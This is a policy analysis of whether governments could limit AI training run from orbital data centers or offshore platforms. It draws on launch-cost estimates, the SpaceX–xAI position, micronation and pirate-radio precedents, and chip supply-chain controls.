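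A government gains some influence over AI when data centers are on its territory, because it can inspect them, tax them or cut off their electricity. Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Vietnam have this influence because the industry has grown quickly there. But *Southeast Asia's AI Data Centre Advantage* (Trajano and Tsyrulneva, 2026) points out that no Southeast Asian country has joined the first orbital projects, which American and Chinese companies lead. An orbital data center has no host country. If an American company put into orbit the capacity it would otherwise have built in Malaysia, the Malaysian government would lose its influence over that capacity, while the US government would keep its authority over the company.

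### Why launching states would gain

Some people see orbital computing as an opportunity for poorer countries, because countries without rockets could rent it instead of building their own. The Space Review's *Space race or space divide* rejects this idea because a foreign government could end the service. It cites the conflict between Iran and the United States, when commercial satellite operators stopped selling images of the region under pressure from the US government. A country that depended on American or Chinese satellites for computing could lose access in the same way.

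The example is weaker than it looks, because the US government can also order an American cloud company to cut off a customer that uses data centers on land. But a host government can seize servers on its own soil, or at least threaten to, and it can't do this with servers in orbit.

Orbits can also fill up. SpaceX plans up to a million satellites, about 70 times the roughly 14,000 active now. By 2025, low orbit held more than 24,000 tracked objects, 76% more than in 2019, according to The Space Review. Countries that launch their first weather or farming satellites in the 2030s would have to steer them through traffic created by richer countries.

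Legal Theory Blog's *Ali on Mega-Constellations and Orbital Data Centres* (2026) summarises a paper of October 2026 in which the legal scholar Muhammad Rabeet Ali warns of "orbital regulatory arbitrage". The state of registry has jurisdiction over a satellite, so a company's choice of where to register could decide which country's law governs the world's data, wherever its users live. In JURIST, Sharma goes further and calls control over computing infrastructure "Digital Soil", a new kind of territory that matters more than land. That is an exaggeration while orbit holds so few chips, but the idea explains why he thinks emerging economies have the most to lose.

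The division may also run between rival blocs. *The cloud is moving into orbit*, from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, suggests that the future cloud may be "divided geopolitically". On 3 September 2026, SpaceX, Blue Origin, Stoke Space and Starcloud withdrew from French president Emmanuel Macron's planned space summit. French officials and Politico attributed their withdrawal to pressure from the White House, which was in dispute with European governments over their efforts to rely less on American space companies. If they are right, the US government already uses its space companies as instruments of foreign policy.

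### What a launch costs

The argument matters only if companies can afford to put large amounts of computing into orbit. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates that launch now costs about $1,500 per kilogram. It estimates that solar power in orbit would cost the same as off-grid power on land if launch costs fell to about $250 per kilogram, and that a whole orbital data center would cost the same as one on land if they fell to about $100. It thinks only Starship, which SpaceX is developing, could reach those launch costs soon.

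Starship has a booster, which lifts it off the ground, and an upper stage called the ship, which reaches orbit. Forethought assumes that they cost about $60 million and $30 million to build. The cost per kilogram is then

($60 million ÷ booster flights + $30 million ÷ ship flights + operations) ÷ payload.

If each stage flies ten times, operations cost $5 million a flight and the payload is 150 tonnes, the launch cost is $14 million ÷ 150,000 kg, or about $93 per kilogram.

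| Reuse | Flights per booster | Flights per ship | Payload (tonnes) | Cost per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 200 | $475 |
| Booster only | 10 | 1 | 180 | $228 |
| Both stages | 10 | 10 | 150 | $93 |
| Both stages, as often as a well-used Falcon booster | 25 | 25 | 150 | $51 |

A reusable rocket carries less payload because a stage that lands must keep some fuel. At 25 flights per rocket, each flight costs about $4 million in operations and $3.6 million in hardware. Forethought expects the cost to fall to about $32 per kilogram at 50 flights, with nearly two-thirds of the saving coming from spreading the cost of building the rocket over more flights. SpaceX has flown one booster of its older rocket, Falcon, 33 times, but about 15 flights is typical.

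Starship made progress in 2026 but did not reach the last two rows of the table. Its redesigned third version first flew on 22 May (Wall, 2026, *SpaceX will launch Starship, the world's largest rocket, on critical Flight 13*). Flight 14 in September was the first to put a ship into orbit. Flight 15 lifted off on 13 November, released 26 Starlink satellites and circled the Earth 14 times. The next day, SpaceX caught the ship with its launch tower's mechanical arms, the first such catch of a spacecraft returning from orbit (International Business Times, *SpaceX Catches Starship With Chopsticks for First Time After 14 Orbits*).

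The booster fared worse and ended up in the water, according to PBS News' *SpaceX’s Starship soars into orbit after booster malfunction thwarts double catch attempt* (2026). SpaceX had previously caught three boosters, most recently in March 2025, according to Business Today's *SpaceX Starship's 15th test flight*. It has yet to fly any ship twice. Tesla Mag's *Starship vol 16* (2026) found no official date for the next flight as of 1 December, though Xataka's *Una red de control aéreo, un aviso a navegantes y unas restricciones* inferred from aviation and coast guard notices that it might be 16 December.

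The number of flights matters as much as the price. Forethought estimates that 145 launches a year, the most that existing US site approvals allow, could put about 0.5 gigawatts of data centers into orbit. At that rate the reference cluster would need

150 to 200 MW ÷ (500 MW ÷ 145 launches) ≈ 44 to 58 launches.

Starship flew four times between May and the end of November 2026. At four flights a year, lifting the cluster would take 11 to 15 years. SpaceX expects its satellites to be much lighter. Its application to the US regulator assumed that launching a million tonnes a year would supply 100 gigawatts, according to Introl's *The Orbital Data Center Race*. At that weight per gigawatt, the number of flights would fall to 10 to 13. The company wants each Starship to fly three times a day, according to Forethought, but its fastest turnaround so far is nine days, with a Falcon rocket.

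### Rival rockets

Forethought thinks the closest competitors are three to five years behind. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's space company, landed a booster of its New Glenn rocket in November 2025. But New Glenn carries only 45 tonnes, so lifting the reference cluster would take roughly 145 to 195 flights. Blue Origin has also shelved its work on reusing the upper stage. A version that can carry more than 70 tonnes may arrive in 2027, and Xataka reports that the next New Glenn flights are also due that year.

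China's Long March 9 is designed to carry 150 tonnes, as much as a reusable Starship, but Forethought does not expect it to fly until 2030 to 2033. Forethought finds no comparable programme in Europe, Japan or India. It made these estimates in May 2026, before a Starship had reached orbit, so SpaceX's lead may have grown since.

The table shows SpaceX's own costs, and it could charge other companies much more while it has no rival. On Forethought's assumptions, the reference cluster would weigh 6,600 to 8,700 tonnes, which SpaceX could launch for $0.6 billion to $0.8 billion at $93 per kilogram. At today's price of $1,500 per kilogram, a customer would pay $10 billion to $13 billion, more than three times the $3 billion that 100,000 H100s would cost at $30,000 each. SpaceX would probably charge large customers less than that, but it would have little reason to charge them close to its own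 cost.

### Who owns the projects

SpaceX also has the largest plans for computing in orbit. It merged with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on 2 February 2026 in a deal that valued the two at $1.25 trillion, according to Introl. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio spectrum in the United States, has since approved Starmind, SpaceX's constellation of up to a million satellites. One company therefore builds the cheapest large rocket, trains frontier models and has permission for the largest orbital data center.

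Forethought worries that this could concentrate power in a single company. SpaceX might build orbital data centers at a loss at first to secure the market and the best orbits before anyone else has a comparable rocket. Its partnership with Nvidia could reinforce that advantage. On 1 December 2026, Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, a satellite computing platform it designed with SpaceX, though other operators may also be able to use it, according to *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026).

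Most of the other companies with plans for orbital computing are American. *To ODC or Not to ODC* (Shi and Christensen, 2026), written for the Secure World Foundation, a US organisation that studies space policy, names SpaceX, Blue Origin, Axiom Space, Starcloud, Google with the satellite company Planet, and Nvidia, but only one Chinese company, Beijing Orbital Twilight Technology. UA.News' *Kosmiczny wyścig o sztuczną inteligencję* (2026) points out that Blue Origin's plan would also give its New Glenn rocket a steady customer. Starcloud has raised $170 million at a valuation of $1.1 billion, according to Fierce Network's *Space data centers*.

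| Project | Owner | Rockets | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starmind | SpaceX (US) | Its own | FCC approval for up to a million satellites; first launches planned for 2027 |
| Sunrise | Blue Origin (US) | Its own | Application for up to 51,600 satellites, March 2026 |
| Suncatcher | Google, with Planet (US) | Must buy launches | Announced in November 2025 |
| Starcloud | Starcloud (US) | Must buy launches | One 60 kg test satellite, with a single H100 |
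| Three-Body Computing Constellation | China | Chinese | 12 satellites in operation; has run Alibaba's Qwen3 model |
| Orbital computing cloud | Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications (China) | Chinese | In regular operation, with more than 100 users |

Google and Starcloud depend on a launch company for every satellite, and SpaceX, the cheapest likely supplier, competes with them. Blue Origin's rocket gives them an alternative, but Blue Origin is also American.

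The Chinese projects are small but already running. The university's service connects satellites, ground stations and data centers on land, and the Lowy Institute reports that it has completed hundreds of computing tasks. *Evaluating Space Based Data Center Architectures* (National Security Data and Policy Institute, 2026), by a University of Virginia group, describes the Three-Body constellation as part of a wider military and intelligence strategy. It concludes that the United States should judge orbital computing by whether it preserves a military and technological advantage, as well as by cost.

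So far, orbital computing has given launching countries little power. Starcloud's satellite carries a hundred-thousandth as many chips as the reference cluster. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026) found that large orbital data centers would need bigger solar arrays than any yet launched or assembled in space. An analyst quoted by S&P Global cautions that companies often apply for far more satellites than they launch. Forethought expects no meaningful share of AI compute to be in orbit before 2030, but finds it credible that much or even most new capacity could go there during the 2030s. By then, chip production might limit growth more than launch capacity does, in which case the countries that design and make chips would keep much of their present power.

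### Whether a few owners are easier to govern

Concentration should make an agreement simpler, because almost all the companies with serious plans for orbital computing are American or Chinese, and limits might need the consent of only two governments. Sastry and colleagues make a similar point about chip factories. Inspection might also be easier, because every chip bound for orbit passes through one of a few launch sites. Inspectors could examine the payloads of 44 to 58 flights more easily than they could search the world for hidden warehouses.

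This view assumes that the launching states want limits. The US government depends on SpaceX. NASA has committed about $3.2 billion to Starship, which it needs to land astronauts on the Moon, while SpaceX has put in at least $15 billion of its own money, according to Business Today. SpaceX could therefore do without NASA's money more easily than NASA could do without Starship. On 1 December the company's schedule also included NROL-132, a launch for the agency that runs US spy satellites.

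American officials present orbital computing as a national asset. When the FCC approved Starmind, its chairman, Brendan Carr, said such projects would "reinforce our economic leadership", according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites*. Amazon's Kuiper Systems, the satellite company Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had asked the FCC to refuse. *The Orbital Enclosure*, a progressive opinion piece in Common Dreams, accuses a single domestic regulator of giving shared space to an ally of the president. The charge of favouritism is hard to prove, and SpaceX did accept conditions, such as testing satellites at a lower altitude before raising them. Those conditions reduce the risk of collisions and debris but do not limit what the chips may compute.

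The US government can direct its space companies when it chooses to. It pressed them to stop selling images of the Iran conflict, and reportedly pressed four of them to leave Macron's summit. In both cases it was pursuing its own foreign policy. Concentrated launch capacity seems to make governance easier when the launching state shares the goal, and harder when other countries want something that would make the launching state give up its lead. A limit on frontier training in orbit would be the second kind of case for both the United States and China.

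### What states without launchers can do

A government without rockets can still refuse a satellite operator access to its market. Operators need a country's permission, often called landing rights, to offer a service there, and the government can attach conditions before the service begins. Ali draws on Pakistan's emerging rules for foreign satellite broadband. The effect of a refusal on the operator depends on the size of the market. Refusal by the European Union or India could cost an operator a great deal of revenue, while a small country could probably only deprive its own citizens of the service.

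Blocking the signal is harder than refusing a licence. Iran jammed Starlink in 2026, at one point causing the loss of more than 80% of data packets, according to Forethought. SpaceX reduced the loss to around 10% in some areas but did not fully restore the service. A determined government can make a satellite service unreliable on its territory, but it has to keep responding to the operator's countermeasures.

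Any government can also object through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits. Countries, including those without rockets, register their planned networks there, and later applicants generally have to coordinate with earlier ones to avoid interference. But an objection has to concern interference, and the ITU cannot switch off a satellite or fine its owner. Its rules cover radio, not the laser links that SpaceX plans to use between its satellites. An objection could therefore complicate a satellite's link to the ground without affecting its computing.

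Countries that host ground stations also have some bargaining power. The National Security Data and Policy Institute notes Chinese ground infrastructure in Africa and South America, which host governments could threaten to close. Laser links between satellites weaken the threat, since the satellites can relay data to a station in another country.

Buying satellites would protect a country better than renting time on them. The buyer would count as a launching state and could keep jurisdiction by putting the satellite on its own register. The launch company could refuse to fly the satellite but could not take it back afterwards. However, Forethought assumes a working life of only five years, during which about 38% of the chips would fail, and the country would then have to ask for another launch. It would also need an American export licence if the chips were on the US control list and the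 US required a licence for that country.

Ali proposes rules that would help states as a group. Companies would have to show a genuine link with the country where they register a satellite, and no constellation could occupy more than a proportionate share of an orbit. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea already requires a genuine link between a ship and its flag state, yet Panama and Liberia still register large numbers of foreign-owned ships. A limit on each constellation's share would do more to restrain SpaceX, but the United States would have to accept it. The Space Review's proposed moratorium on large orbital data centers would likewise need the consent of the two governments with the most to lose.

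### What would settle the dispute

Launch prices would show whether orbital computing will matter at all. Forethought thinks it could compete with data centers on land three to five years after May 2026 if Starship's development stays on track. Google researchers are more cautious and call $200 per kilogram plausible by the mid-2030s, according to TechTarget's *When orbital AI data centers become business reality*. They calculate that at that price, power in orbit would cost about $810 per kilowatt per year, down from $14,700 today and within the range of $570 to $3,000 for US data centers. If SpaceX still charges outside customers far more than $250 per kilogram in 2035, orbital computing will probably remain a small business, or one that only SpaceX can afford.

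SpaceX's likely rivals would leave launch power concentrated in the United States and China. A reusable New Glenn would make Google and Starcloud less dependent on SpaceX, but it would leave other countries just as dependent on the United States. If China's Long March 9 flew regularly, those countries could choose between two suppliers and might get better terms from both. Only a large rocket from Europe, India or Japan would add a supplier outside the two leading AI powers, and none is expected soon.

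The evidence still missing is a case in which a launching state restrained its own leading company. The United States did something similar with chip export controls that reduced Nvidia's sales in China, but its aim was to hold back a rival, and it has since licensed hundreds of thousands of chips for Chinese buyers. It would be a harder test if American regulators refused SpaceX launches or spectrum because of a model it intended to train, or if China let foreign inspectors examine the Three-Body satellites before launch. The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses US launches, is considering whether to allow up to 100 Starship flights a year from Texas, with public comment open until 7 December 2026. The review is environmental, so even a refusal would reveal little about whether the US government would limit the computing itself.

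## How states ended micronations, seasteads and offshore radio stations

No government has yet had to shut down a data center outside its territory, but since the 1960s several have had to deal with other attempts to operate outside national law. Some people built artificial islands and declared them republics, others broadcast pop music from ships, and one company persuaded a government to exempt its district from most national law. The table gives the time from the founders' claim, or the start of operations, to the state's response.

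| Case | What the founders claimed | Who acted | Means | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REM platform, North Sea (1964) | Freedom to broadcast from outside territorial waters | Netherlands | New law, then a landing | 4 months |
| Radio ships off Britain (from 1964) | Freedom to broadcast from the high seas | Britain and its neighbours | Criminal penalties for suppliers, staff and advertisers | Over 3 years; far longer for Radio Caroline |
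| Sealand, North Sea (1967) | An independent principality | Britain | Wider territorial sea | 20 years; the occupants are still there |
| Rose Island, Adriatic (1968) | An independent republic | Italy | Police landing, then explosives | 55 days to the landing, 9 months to demolition |
| Minerva, South Pacific (1972) | An independent republic | Tonga | Annexation and a landing | 5 months |
| Floating islands, French Polynesia (2017) | A special legal zone, by agreement | French Polynesia | Letting the agreement lapse | 1 year |
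| Seastead off Phuket (2019) | A home outside Thai jurisdiction | Thailand | Navy | 2 months |
| Próspera, Honduras (zone law of 2013) | Its own rules, courts and taxes, under Honduran law | Honduras | Repeal, then a court ruling | Over 4 years from repeal, and unfinished |

### Sending the navy or the police

Giorgio Rosa, an Italian engineer, built a platform of about 400 square metres off Rimini, just outside the six-nautical-mile territorial sea that Italy then claimed. He opened it to visitors in 1967 and declared it independent on 1 May 1968. Italian police took it over 55 days later, and the navy blew it up in February 1969. Italy's highest administrative court rejected the owners' appeal that November. Rosa was an Italian citizen, so no other government had a reason to object.

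The Republic of Minerva's remote location did little to protect it. Its founder, the Las Vegas property developer Michael Oliver, had sand piled onto two reefs more than 400 kilometres from Tonga's main island, and his group declared independence on 19 January 1972. In June the king of Tonga proclaimed the reefs Tongan, and an expedition raised Tonga's flag there. Neighbouring states backed Tonga's claim. When another group of Americans occupied the reefs in 1982, Tongan soldiers removed them after about three weeks.

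The seastead off Phuket was a cabin on a floating column, about 14 nautical miles from shore. Chad Elwartowski, an American, and his partner Supranee Thepdet began living there in early 2019. In April the Thai navy accused them of threatening the country's sovereignty, an offence that can carry the death penalty. The couple had already fled, and the navy took the cabin ashore. The site was outside Thailand's territorial sea but well inside its exclusive economic zone, where a coastal state has authority over artificial structures.

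The Dutch government had a weaker legal position in 1964, because no such zone existed. A private company had built a platform just outside Dutch waters for a radio and television station, Radio and TV Noordzee. Treaty law at the time gave coastal states control over platforms that exploited the seabed, which did not include a television studio. According to Robertson (1982), *The Suppression of Pirate Radio Broadcasting*, the government argued that international law could not leave a place without legal authority, that a state could act beyond its territory to protect its control of the airwaves, and that if several states had a claim, the nearest should have priority. Parliament passed a law on that basis, and officials landed on the platform and closed the transmitter. No other state protested.

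All four landings came within the 165 days that the reference cluster would need for a record training run. But the fastest would still have been too slow to prevent a large one. In the 55 days before the police reached Rose Island, the cluster could have performed

55 × 3 × 10^24 ≈ 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP,

which is above California's threshold. The comparison is a little unfair to Italy, since Rosa's platform had been open for months before he declared independence and the government could have acted earlier. The builders of a 150-megawatt cluster would give at least as much notice, unless they fitted it out in a foreign shipyard and sailed it to its site.

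None of the four projects was on a ship registered by a foreign government. Boarding such a ship would have broken the rule that only a ship's flag state may stop it on the high seas.

### Moving the boundary

Britain closed several offshore radio stations by changing how it measured its territorial sea. The stations occupied abandoned anti-aircraft forts in the Thames Estuary, and the government's first attempt to remove them failed because the forts were outside the three nautical miles that Britain then claimed. In 1964 Britain adopted new baselines, the lines from which a state measures its territorial sea, and drew them across the mouths of bays. As Robertson recounts, this put the forts in British waters and brought the broadcasters under British law.

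Roy Bates, a former army major, ran one of these stations. After a court fined him, he moved to Roughs Tower, a fort about seven nautical miles off Suffolk that was still outside the territorial limit. On 2 September 1967 he declared it the Principality of Sealand. The following year his family fired warning shots at a vessel working nearby. Prosecutors charged Bates and his son Michael with firearms offences, but in November 1968 an English judge ruled that the court had no jurisdiction because the tower was outside territorial waters.

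The ruling is the best evidence in the record that people can leave a state's reach by leaving its territory. However, the judge decided only how far English firearms law extended and did not recognise Sealand as a state. A German court considered whether Sealand was a state in 1978, when a man with a Sealand title argued that he had given up German nationality. It held that a man-made platform could not be a state's territory.

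Britain extended its territorial sea to 12 nautical miles in October 1987, which put Roughs Tower well inside it. Most countries already accepted that limit, and Sealand was at most a minor consideration in the decision. Italy and the Netherlands also moved to 12 nautical miles, so the sites of Rose Island and the Dutch platform are now in territorial waters too. The exclusive economic zone extended coastal states' jurisdiction over platforms much further. Robertson concluded from the draft UN Convention on the Law of the Sea that this jurisdiction would cover broadcasting platforms, since they served an economic purpose.

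A seasteader who relies on being just outside a country's maritime limit runs the risk that its government will extend that limit. Governments cannot extend their limits into orbit, because no state may claim territory there.

### Punishing suppliers, staff and advertisers

The radio ships are the closest precedent for a data center at sea. They were commercial ventures that used equipment governments regulated on land, and their owners went to sea because of that regulation. Most European countries had state broadcasting monopolies that played little pop music. By the mid-1960s, as many as eleven unauthorised stations were operating from ships and platforms off northern Europe. A 1966 survey paid for by Radio Caroline estimated that it and Radio London each had more than eight million listeners.

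In 1959 the members of the International Telecommunication Union banned broadcasting from ships, aircraft and other floating objects outside national territory. But the union had no power to enforce the ban, and its members forgot to include platforms fixed to the seabed. Enforcement on the high seas was up to the flag state, and one of Radio Caroline's two ships was reportedly registered in Panama.

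Britain's navy could easily have boarded the radio ships. Robertson suggests that it held back partly because of an unrelated dispute over Iceland's attempt to extend its fishing limits. If Britain had claimed powers over foreign ships on the high seas, Iceland could have cited the precedent. Countries with large navies usually have the most to lose from weakening the freedom of the seas. The United States would face the same difficulty if it wanted to seize a foreign-flagged ship full of AI chips.

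Parliament went after everyone who dealt with the ships instead. Under the *Marine, &c. Broadcasting (Offences) Act 1967*, British subjects committed an offence if they operated a station on the high seas. It was also an offence to do any of the following in Britain, on a British ship or, for a British subject, anywhere on the high seas:

- supply the ship, install or repair its transmitter, or hire its crew
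- carry goods or people to it, or supply goods for the "sustentation or comfort" of those on board
- provide records for broadcast, or appear as an announcer or performer
- advertise on the station, or publish its programme times

The maximum penalty was two years in prison and an unlimited fine, and company directors who consented to an offence were personally liable. Prosecutors did not have to prove that an advertiser had paid. If a broadcast implied that a company had supplied or sponsored a programme, the company had to show that it had not. A boatman could still take a doctor to a sick crew member or rescue people from a wreck.

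The Act came into force at midnight on 14 August 1967, and Radio London closed that day. According to *Shutting down pop stations*, from the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, the Labour government wanted to preserve the BBC's monopoly. The BBC opened a pop station, Radio 1, about six weeks later, which must also have reduced demand for the pirate stations.

Robertson stresses that Britain needed no new legal theory, since any state may punish acts on its own soil and acts by its own nationals. Britain could have done so when the first ships arrived, but it lacked the political will until members of the Council of Europe agreed in 1965 to pass such laws together. The agreement also mattered in practice because a station aimed at Britain could buy its food and fuel in another country. Advertisers were hard to trace through chains of subsidiaries, while boatmen and technicians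 were easy to find. Ireland followed with the similarly titled *Broadcasting (Offences) Act, 1968* (Irish Statute Book, 1968).

Radio Caroline showed how long a determined operator could survive. It moved its offices and supply boats to Amsterdam, where such support was legal until 1974. It mixed dummy advertisements with real ones so prosecutors could not tell which companies had paid. It broadcast intermittently until its ship sank in a storm in March 1980 (Robertson gives 1979), and returned on another ship in 1983.

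By then governments had agreed on a stronger power, in Article 109 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. It allows a state to prosecute unauthorised broadcasters if it is their ship's flag state, they are its nationals, it registered their platform, people on its territory can receive the broadcasts, or the broadcasts interfere with its authorised radio. Any of these states may arrest the broadcasters on the high seas and seize their equipment. Nine European countries proposed the article in 1974, and Robertson found no record of any opposition. He called it "an exercise in overkill", because ordinary laws had already dealt with most of the stations and the article weakened the flag state's exclusive authority.

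Dutch officials boarded Radio Caroline's new ship in international waters in August 1989, before the United Nations (1982) convention took effect in November 1994. They removed much of the ship's equipment, with British officials present. Parliament gave British officers their own boarding powers in 1990.

Article 109 would not let a navy board a floating data center, because it applies only to radio and television broadcasts intended for the general public. States could agree on a similar article for computing. Its most useful provision would give jurisdiction to any state where the public can receive the service. This would work for a ship that sells access to a model, but not for one that only trains a model, because the public receives no service from it.

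The same difference makes the 1967 Act a limited guide to training. The stations needed fresh food, fuel, staff and advertising revenue every week, and most of the money had to come from the country that wanted to close them. Robertson thought that a station with a foreign crew, foreign suppliers and foreign advertisers could avoid the nationality rules but would probably not last. A training run is finite and needs no customers until it ends, so laws modelled on the 1967 Act would have to stop the chips and the money before the ship sailed. Such laws could work against a company selling inference much as the Act worked against Radio London.

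### Withdrawing the host's consent

The Seasteading Institute tried to avoid a conflict by seeking a government's agreement first. In January 2017 it signed a memorandum with French Polynesia, an overseas territory of France, to study floating islands in a lagoon under a special legal framework. Many residents opposed the plan, and elections were due in 2018. Early that year the government announced that the memorandum had never been binding and had expired at the end of 2017. Nobody had built anything, so the government lost almost nothing by withdrawing.

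Honduras found it much harder to withdraw consent. Próspera, a district on the Caribbean island of Roatán backed by Peter Thiel, is the kind of charter city that Patri Friedman now prefers to seasteads. It set up its own rules, special courts and a separate tax system, according to El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026). Its legal basis was weak from the start. The Honduran Supreme Court struck down an earlier version of these zones in 2012. Congress then removed four of the judges and amended the constitution to create the zones again, according to PeaceLink's activist account, *Torna l'offensiva per privatizzare intere porzioni del Paese*.

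A later Congress repealed the zones' legal basis in 2022, and on 20 September 2024 the Supreme Court declared the zones unconstitutional. The judges were unanimous on that point and ruled eight to seven that the zones had been void from the beginning, according to El Heraldo's *La PGR espera que Próspera busque conciliación con el Estado de Honduras*.

The company did not challenge the repeal in Honduran courts. In December 2022 it started an arbitration under the free trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic, as Wolters Kluwer's *A Local Remedies Pitfall Avoided—for Now* explains. The case is at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body. Honduras left ICSID in August 2024, but the case continued. In February 2025 the tribunal rejected the argument that the company should have gone to the local courts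 first, partly because the Supreme Court had already upheld the repeal and an appeal there would have been futile, according to Proceso Digital's *Honduras pierde primera batalla ante CIADI por demanda de Honduras Prospera Inc*.

Honduras then asked the tribunal to decide its other objections to jurisdiction before hearing the merits. The tribunal refused on 19 March in ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026) because the objections overlapped too much with the merits, according to Mealey's *Honduras’ Bid To Bifurcate $1.6B Island City Arbitration Denied By Tribunal* (2026). By then a new Honduran president had signed the ICSID convention again, and the country rejoined in August. The company has cut its claim from $10.7 billion to about $1.63 billion. An arbitration expert quoted in El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto tras casi dos años* (2026) expects an award in 2028.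 The tribunal could order Honduras to pay compensation but could not force it to revive the zones.

Meanwhile Próspera has carried on. On 15 September 2026 it swore in a "civil prosecutor" whose powers included forced tax collection. The state attorney's office responded by filing a criminal complaint accusing him and the official who swore him in of treason and usurping public functions, according to El Heraldo's *PGR acusa a dos figuras de ZEDE Próspera por traición*. The company proposed talks the next day, and in October the state attorney said he was open to a settlement. Próspera's chief executive put its peak at about 600 companies and 3,500 jobs, according to La Prensa's *El futuro de las Zedes sigue pendiente de una solución legal*. Firms in the zones still operate, but without the legal regime that attracted them. Juan Carlos Barrientos, a constitutional lawyer, told La Prensa that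 the firms had kept their property and could carry on under ordinary Honduran law.

Próspera has lost its autonomy under Honduran law but kept much of it in practice. Almost two and a half years passed between the repeal and the court's ruling, enough time for the reference cluster to complete five record training runs in a row. If a government invited such a cluster and later changed its mind, its courts and an investment treaty might similarly slow it down. The government could still apply practical pressure that Italy did not need on Rose Island, such as cutting off the electricity.

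### Whether governments would tolerate a frontier cluster

Sealand has survived British objections for nearly sixty years, and the Bates family still runs it. HavenCo, which began hosting servers there in 2000 as a data haven, failed as a business. Britain has had clear authority over the fort since 1987 but has not removed the occupants. An eviction could have led to violence, and Britain would have gained little from taking a rusting fort with a handful of people on it.

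Being small and harmless did not protect the other enclaves. Rose Island offered visitors little more than a bar and souvenir stamps, and the seastead off Phuket was a home for two, yet both were gone within months. Their founders had publicly denied a nearby state's authority, which the state could easily restore. Governments seem to have had a similar motive for acting against offshore radio. By Robertson's figures, 315 of Europe's 521 medium-wave stations were breaking the agreed frequency plan in May 1967, most of them on land. Governments nevertheless concentrated on the few at sea, which competed with their monopolies.

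Size can sometimes protect a project. Próspera, by far the largest on the list, has lasted partly because closing it would eliminate jobs and cost perhaps $1.63 billion. Its investors can also rely on a treaty with the United States, while none of the founders who lost their platforms had a government that would defend them. The list is biased towards projects that failed or attracted publicity, so it would omit an operator who went to sea quietly and claimed nothing.

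Governments that wanted to limit frontier training would not see the reference cluster as small or harmless, because a run that evaded a treaty limit would challenge the authority of every state that had signed. But the states that acted in these cases were hosts, neighbours or targets of the broadcasts. A cluster on the high seas, hundreds of kilometres from any coast, would not threaten a neighbour's sovereignty. Any objection would have to come from a distant state, which would face the flag-state rule that deterred Britain. The operator could help itself by not claiming independence, which Del Complex did claim.

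A few hundred chips on a registered barge could probably last, as Sealand has, because few governments would think them worth a confrontation. A cluster of 100,000 chips could expect to be left alone only until a powerful government learned what it was for. It would then need a state willing to protect it, and a flag of convenience is unlikely to be enough. Panama did not prevent the 1989 boarding of Radio Caroline's ship, which had once flown its flag. No navy on the list had to confront a ship that a major power was willing to defend, so we cannot infer from these cases what would happen if China or the United States protected the cluster.

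## Whether a cluster outside regulation could get enough chips

An operator outside national territory can charter a ship or build a platform, but it has to buy its AI chips from an industry with very few producers. The amount it needs is small for that industry. Epoch AI, a research group that compiles data on AI, estimates that Nvidia will ship 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, with the processing power of 23 million H100s. At that average, the reference cluster's 100,000 H100-equivalents are about 26,000 new chips, and Nvidia ships that many in

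100,000 ÷ (23,000,000 ÷ 365) ≈ 1.6 days.

Total chip output is therefore large enough to supply the cluster. To stop the cluster, a government would have to make sellers refuse to sell to it, and trace chips well enough that middlemen could not pass them on.

### From the lithography machine to the server

A company such as Nvidia or AMD designs the chip. TSMC prints the design on silicon wafers with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML makes, and cuts the wafers into logic dies, the pieces that do the arithmetic. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking memory dies. TSMC then mounts logic and memory side by side on a base of very fine wiring, a step known as advanced packaging. Nvidia's Blackwell chip joins two large logic dies with eight stacks of memory. Server makers build the finished chips into servers, which they sell to data center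 owners, often through resellers.

| Step | Companies | Effect of a refusal to sell | How easily authorities could trace the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Limits future factories, not chips already made | Easily: one seller and few buyers |
| Logic dies and packaging | TSMC for nearly all advanced chips | Stops new chips after some months | Easily: a handful of plants |
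| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Stops new chips after some months | Fairly easily, though Chinese firms have smuggled some |
| Sale of finished chips | Nvidia, AMD and a few others | Stops a customer the seller can identify | As far as the first buyer |
| Servers and resale | Supermicro, Dell, Asus and many resellers | The customer tries another seller | With difficulty |

Chips are hardest to track at the end of the supply chain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a server maker. US export rules still apply if a reseller later moves a chip from a Malaysian warehouse to a ship on the high seas, but officials have to find out that it has moved.

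Most chips never enter the resale trade. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). An operator who wanted to buy quietly would have to look among the rest, mostly Nvidia chips sold to smaller cloud companies.

### Koopmanschap and Barten's three problems

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any stock of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under control. They divide this into three sub-problems: preventing misuse of monitored chips, preventing new chips from reaching unmonitored sites, and detecting existing hidden chips. For each, they look for an enforcement breaking point, the compute threshold at which the measures stop working. They compare eight published proposals for international agreements and find that most of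 the attention goes to monitored chips.

Only four of the eight specify thresholds. Their outright limits on a training run range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The reference cluster would pass the lowest in about eight hours and the highest in 331 days.

Inspectors would check monitored chips with cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared work. If doubts remained, they could shut the whole site down. Shutting it down requires physical access, so on a foreign-flagged ship or a satellite, someone else would have to agree to turn the power off.

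New chips are the easier problem, because the authorities could track each one from the factory through packaging to its data center. They could also refuse transfers outside the agreement by default and halt factories they could not track. Tracking chips and restricting transfers work at any threshold. Halting factories becomes less reliable as the threshold falls, because a small, less advanced factory might then make enough chips and would be easier to hide.

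Detecting hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that investigators could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody disguised them, but far fewer below that size.

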